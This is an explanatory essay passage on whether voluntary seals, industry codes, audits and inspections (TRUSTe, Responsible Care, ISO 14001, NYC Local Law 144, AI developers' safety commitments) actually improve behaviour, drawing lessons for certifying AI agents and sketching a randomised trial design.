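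Of the 924 sites with a TRUSTe seal, 50 (5.4 per cent) were untrustworthy by these tests, compared with 2.5 per cent of sites without the seal. A well-informed visitor should therefore have trusted a site slightly less on seeing the seal. One certified company made advertising software that was known to install itself without consent and could disguise itself as a printer driver.

The membership also got worse over time. None of TRUSTe's 28 members in January 1998 were sites that SiteAdvisor later rated untrustworthy, but 3.4 per cent of its 1,554 members in January 2006 were. Edelman suggests that reputable early members built the seal's reputation, which worse sites could then profit from because users were slow to notice the change. The early holders of AIUC-1 certificates also include well-known companies, so their record may be a poor guide to how later applicants will behave.

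The study has some weaknesses. Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. TRUSTe's rules didn't limit how much email a site could send or what its downloads could contain, so the tests partly measured things the seal never covered. The historical figures also assume that sites had always behaved as they did when SiteAdvisor tested them.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of Edelman's findings, replying that 12 per cent of applicants failed to earn a certificate and that every certified site had to change something first. Both claims could be true without contradicting Edelman, who measured sites only after they had joined. TRUSTe may have improved bad sites slightly and still had worse members than the web as a whole.

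A rival seal, BBBOnLine, examined applicants in more detail and required a satisfactory record of handling complaints. Only 3 of its 287 sites (1 per cent) were untrustworthy. With so few untrustworthy sites, the difference from uncertified sites was not statistically significant, and among sites with sign-up forms or downloads, the estimate suggested that certified sites were less trustworthy than uncertified ones. The detailed checks created a backlog. BBBOnLine reported only 631 privacy certificates in all, then closed the programme to new applicants.

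TRUSTe's checks after certification were no stronger than its entry checks. It received 3,416 complaints from January 2003 onwards and concluded that none required a member to change anything. In 2014, the FTC alleged that TRUSTe had skipped its promised annual recertification more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe settled the case.

### Chemical companies under Responsible Care

The US chemical industry's trade association created Responsible Care in 1989, after the Bhopal disaster in India killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of chemical companies everywhere. Every member of the association had to adopt its six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to keep reducing their waste but did not specify by how much.

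In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox followed 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They used the plants' legally required reports on 246 toxic chemicals, weighted by toxicity, and compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and industry. They could therefore examine which companies joined the voluntary scheme separately from whether members improved.

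Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to join the scheme, as were large companies and those with well-known names. King and Lenox suggest that dirty companies had the most to gain, since membership offered advice on reducing pollution and some protection against blame after an accident.

King and Lenox also found no sign that Responsible Care sped up its members' progress. In the comparison across companies, members reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. The difference was no longer significant when King and Lenox compared each company only with its own past, but that method relied on the few companies that joined or left the programme. The results are therefore only weak evidence that Responsible Care slowed its members down.

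The industry's total emissions, weighted for toxicity, fell by nearly half over the decade. The comparison with non-members shows that the fall probably had causes other than the programme. A report that looked only at members before and after 1990 could have credited the programme with the whole fall. King and Lenox allow that the programme may have helped indirectly by turning public attention to companies outside it.

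Members might also have looked dirtier because they reported their emissions more honestly. The study measured only emissions, but the codes also covered emergency planning, transport and workers' safety, where members may have done better. Even so, the data are unusually good, and King and Lenox had them only because US law already required companies to publish their emissions. No such law covers the failures of AI agents.

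### Factories with ISO 14001

ISO 14001 is an international standard for managing a company's effect on the environment, much as ISO/IEC 42001 is for managing AI. A certified factory has to set environmental goals, assign responsibility for them and correct problems, but it doesn't have to keep pollution below any particular level. Outside auditors check the factory's management system before certification and every year afterwards. Early estimates of the initial cost ranged from $25,000 to more than $100,000 per factory.

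Potoski and Prakash, in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, studied 3,709 US facilities subject to clean-air rules, 151 of which had certificates by the end of 2001. They measured how much of 2000 and 2001 each facility spent in breach of those rules. Facilities with middling compliance records in 1995 and 1996 were more likely to certify than those that always complied or never did.

Potoski and Prakash estimated that certification reduced the time facilities spent in breach by about 7 percentage points, or 25 days a year, after adjusting for past breaches, inspections, size and other differences. Without those adjustments, certified facilities were in breach 11.4 per cent of the time and the others 12.5 per cent, a difference of about four days a year.

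Most of the estimated benefit therefore comes from the statistical adjustment. That is reasonable if the facilities that joined would otherwise have done worse than average. But the method accounts for unmeasured differences between facilities partly by assuming that a facility's emissions affect its compliance only by changing how likely it is to certify. Potoski and Prakash argue that this is plausible because most clean-air rules specify equipment and procedures, not amounts of pollution. They say the result holds without the assumption, though it then depends more on the model's mathematical form. They also lacked data on other voluntary programmes the facilities might have joined.

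*Covenants with weak swords*, a companion paper by the same pair, studied pollution from more than 3,000 facilities and found that certified ones cut their emissions more than uncertified ones did.

*The Strategic Use of Decentralized Institutions* (King, Lenox and Terlaak, 2005) reached a less favourable conclusion by separating the effect of having a management system from the effect of certifying it, which other studies had combined. In its data on US factories from 1995 to 2001, having a system was associated with lower emissions the following year, but there was no significant evidence that certification itself led to improvement. Certified factories also tended to pollute more than others in their industry. Certification was still informative, because certified factories were more likely to have a working system. Factories with distant or foreign customers were the most likely to seek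 it.

King and colleagues warn that most certificates were too recent for them to rule out an effect. They also had to infer whether a factory had a management system from its reports of pollution-reducing work, so they would have missed a good system that had nothing left to fix.

Later research hasn't settled whether ISO 14001 improves environmental performance. Nemati, Zheng and Hu, in *ISO 14001 Standard and Firms’ Environmental Performance*, list several studies that found no relationship. They suggest that some heavy polluters may certify to reduce public pressure and inspections. Potoski and Prakash (2014), in *Global Private Regimes, Domestic Public Law*, found that the standard's effect depends on how strict a country's regulation is. A voluntary standard for AI agents might likewise work only in some countries.

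### Entry checks, audits and sanctions

The four schemes differed in how carefully they checked applicants, whether outsiders audited members and what happened to members that broke the rules.

| | Entry checks | Outside audits of members | Sanctions | Who joined | Evidence of improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe | Mostly self-assessment | Little sign of any | Two certificates revoked in ten years | Worse sites than average | Not measured |
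| BBBOnLine | Detailed review | Complaint handling | Unclear | Possibly better sites | Not measured |
| Responsible Care, to 1996 | Membership of the trade association | None required | No expulsions | Dirtier companies | None found |
| ISO 14001 | Audit of the management system | Yearly | Weak | Middling or poor performers | Mixed |

Entry checks mostly affect which companies get certified. A certifier that takes applicants at their word is easy to join, and a dishonest applicant loses nothing by applying. Strict checks keep out more bad applicants, but BBBOnLine's experience suggests that they also limit how many good ones get in.

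Potoski and Prakash favour outside audits as the explanation for ISO 14001's better results. Managers and regulators repeatedly told them that the yearly visit discouraged companies from letting their systems lapse. In Responsible Care, each company reported its own progress to the association, and one of its board members described the association's approach as a velvet glove with no iron fist inside. The programme later added outside certification, and the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* credits King and Lenox's research with helping to bring about reform.

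The comparison is suggestive but far from conclusive. Potoski and Prakash's main study counted days in breach of the law, while King and Lenox measured pollution, so the two programmes might have differed less if both studies had used the same measure. A handful of schemes in different industries also can't show which feature made the difference.

Nuclear power provides the best example of sanctions. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, US operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. According to King and Lenox, the institute twice passed its assessment of a plant to the government regulator, which then inspected the plant itself and in one case ordered a shutdown. The political scientist Joseph Rees judged the institute highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. It was helped by having few members, limited competition between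 them and a regulator that could close a plant.

On paper, AIUC-1's audits and quarterly tests are better safeguards than Responsible Care had. But a vendor that loses its certificate can keep selling its agent, and AIUC, unlike the nuclear institute, has no arrangement for referring dangerous cases to a regulator.

### Random safety inspections in California

A legal duty removes one kind of selection, because companies don't choose whether the law applies to them. But if every company has the same duty, researchers have no comparison group.

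California's safety rules apply to every workplace in the state, but inspectors can't visit them all, so they choose some at random from industries with many injuries. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces randomly chosen for inspection with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. The study used workers' compensation claims to count injuries between 1996 and 2006.

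Injuries fell by 9.4 per cent at the inspected workplaces relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26 per cent. The first estimate is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 2 to 16 per cent when converted from logarithms. Levine and colleagues found no sign that inspected companies lost sales or jobs, or were more likely to close.

The study wasn't quite an experiment, although its title refers to "randomized" inspections. The US Department of Labor, in a review under the same title, points out that the researchers didn't know which workplaces had been in the draw, so they had to build a comparison group by matching on industry, region and other features. Inspectors also had some discretion over which of the chosen workplaces to visit. The department rates the evidence of cause and effect as moderate.

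The same researchers later studied a federal programme for which they had the list. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* describes the trial, which covered 13,251 dangerous workplaces between 2001 and 2010. Serious injuries fell by about 3 per cent at workplaces chosen by lottery for inspection, and by 4 per cent at those that inspectors visited. If inspections had no effect, a difference of this size would arise by chance about 7 times in 100, so the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

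Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, estimated a larger effect from the federal lottery. Each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a 9 per cent reduction. The estimates may differ partly because the lower one doesn't adjust for inspectors visiting about a quarter of the unchosen workplaces within three years. An inspection cost the agency about $3,400, so it spent between $1,400 and $4,250 for each serious injury avoided. According to Johnson and colleagues, the agency could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by sending inspectors where inspections would help most.

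Both groups of workplaces had the same legal duties throughout, so the change in behaviour came from visits by inspectors who could impose fines. The inspectors also knew what to look for, such as an unguarded blade or a blocked exit. An inspector of AI agents could check a refund limit in much the same way, but would have no comparable list of signs of misalignment.

### New York City's law on hiring tools

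New York City has required outside audits of AI for longer than anywhere else. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has applied to employers that use automated tools to screen candidates for jobs or promotions. An independent auditor must check each tool every year for bias by race and sex, and the employer must publish the results and tell applicants about the tool.

The audit compares how often a tool selects people from different groups. If the tool passes 50 per cent of men and 40 per cent of women, the impact ratio for women is 40/50, or 0.8. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. But the law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.4 and keep using the tool, though ordinary discrimination laws still apply.

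For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5 per cent) and notices to applicants from 13 (about 3 per cent).

These figures don't prove that the other employers broke the law. The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. Some of the 391 may have used no such tool. An outsider who finds nothing on an employer's website can't tell whether the employer is exempt or ignoring the law, a condition that Wright and colleagues call null compliance.

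The few published audits were mostly favourable, with nearly all the ratios above 0.8. The researchers suspected that employers were posting good results and withholding bad ones. Consumer Reports' *New Research* explains that a published report of bias could invite a lawsuit, so a company's lawyers might consider it safer to publish nothing. An audit law can therefore have the same selection problem as a voluntary seal.

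The city can fine an employer up to $500 for a first violation of Local Law 144 and up to $1,500 for each later one. Each day counts separately, so a year of violations could cost more than $500,000. But if an employer puts the chance of being caught at only 1 per cent, the expected fine is about $5,000, far less than the cost of defending a discrimination case.

The chance of being noticed seems to have been low. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed how the city had enforced the law over its first two years. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints and the accuracy of compliance reviews.

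New York City's consumer agency had relied mainly on complaints to enforce Local Law 144, and it received two in two years. Rejected applicants rarely know that software played a part, so they are unlikely to complain about it. When the State Comptroller's auditors made test calls to the city's helpline, operators misdirected three-quarters of them. The agency had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. According to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the city has promised to improve.

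Neither the students nor the Comptroller measured whether hiring tools became less biased, so some employers may have quietly fixed or dropped theirs. Still, most of the information the law was supposed to make public never appeared. An audit duty needs someone to identify who it applies to and check that they comply. A law covering only AI agents that "substantially replace" human decisions would have the same weakness if vendors could decide for themselves what that phrase meant.

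### Promises by AI developers

In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. These included testing models for dangerous abilities before release, protecting model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) from theft, and reporting publicly on what their models could do. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in 2024.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues scored all 16 companies against a detailed checklist, using what each had made public. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, but the average was only a little over half. Scores were lowest for protecting model weights, averaging 17 per cent. Eleven companies scored zero on this, so the other five must have averaged about 54 per cent.

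A company with a low score disclosed little, but it may have done more than it disclosed. Companies have a legitimate reason to keep some security measures secret, so the figure for model weights probably understates what they do. A high score doesn't show that the commitments changed anything, since OpenAI was already testing models and publishing reports on them before July 2023. Without scores from before the commitments, or from similar companies that never made them, nobody can tell whether the commitments improved companies' behaviour or were made by companies that already behaved well.

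Later promises had a clearer effect, at least on whether companies published safety frameworks. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish frameworks defining when a risk would be too great to accept, and four more joined later. By December 2025, METR counted 12 companies with such a policy. Several of them had not published one before Seoul, so the promise may well have prompted them. But the frameworks differ greatly in detail, and eight signatories still hadn't produced one about ten months after the deadline.

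Broader scorecards are less encouraging. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, graded eight developers and gave none of them more than a C+. It judged them by its own view of good practice, not by what they had promised. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index also fell in 2025, although many of the companies it covers had promised openness.

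Vague wording makes it hard for even the public to hold companies to their promises. Google had told the White House that it would publish reports on all significant new models. But when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, it didn't publish a safety report for several weeks. Google explained that the release was experimental, so it, like the New York employers, had decided for itself whether its product was covered.

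### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made one of the most demanding promises in its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, which committed it to stop training a model or hold it back if the necessary safeguards couldn't be put in place in time. The policy appears to have had some effect. In May 2025, Anthropic couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 would give meaningful help to someone making a biological or chemical weapon, so it released the model with stronger protection against theft and misuse. The company credits the policy with speeding up its work on such safeguards. It might have built them anyway, since a company willing to make the promise was probably already more cautious than most.

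In February 2026, Anthropic removed its commitments to pause unilaterally. It argued mainly that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the world could become less safe. It added that tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and that one company might be unable to achieve the strictest safeguards without help from governments or the rest of the industry. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks all developers should do, and still commits the company to publishing regular risk reports.

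The argument about careless rivals has some force, as in the earlier example of two developers who each profit from skipping checks. But rivals were already racing in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. The parts it kept are mostly the easiest ones, such as publishing reports, and it dropped the part that could have made it lose its market position. Nothing outside the company prevented this, whereas a factory that abandons ISO 14001 at least loses its certificate.

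This is only one company, and Anthropic changed its policy openly instead of ignoring it. There is also no public evidence that the old commitment ever stopped a training run, so the change may have mattered less in practice than the reaction suggested. But it does show that a company can withdraw a promise just when it might start to matter. The White House Accord of September 2026 is too recent for anyone to have scored companies' compliance.

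### No results yet for certified agents

No published study compares how often certified and uncertified AI agents fail. Vendors have announced that their agents passed, and some have described what the auditors tested, but an agent must pass to be certified, so these announcements don't show how it performed afterwards. The Illinois audits can't provide this evidence soon, because they don't begin until 2028 and cover model developers.

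AIUC could show buyers how much each agent improved during certification by publishing the agent's failure rate on the first test and on fresh tests after the vendor's repairs. It should already have these records. They would not show whether the improvement lasted or carried over to real customers.

A lottery would be a better test. If more vendors apply than the auditors can handle in six months, AIUC could decide at random who goes first. All the vendors compared would have chosen to apply, so selection couldn't explain a difference between those already certified and those still waiting. Both groups would have to record wrong refunds in the same way, including the ones customers never complain about.

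Such a trial needn't be very large. If agents made an average of 10 wrong refunds per 10,000, with a standard deviation between vendors of 10, and certification halved the average, about 63 vendors in each group would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change. If the researchers also had each vendor's error rate from before the lottery, and it had a correlation of 0.8 with the later rate, about 23 in each group would be enough.

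The lottery could detect an effect only on common failures. If one agent in 1,000 causes a serious accident each year, there would probably be none in either group of a 46-vendor trial. The lottery would also measure the effect only on vendors that wanted a certificate. Vendors that would seek one only if the law required it might improve more, because they have more faults to fix, or less, because they would look for the cheapest way to pass.
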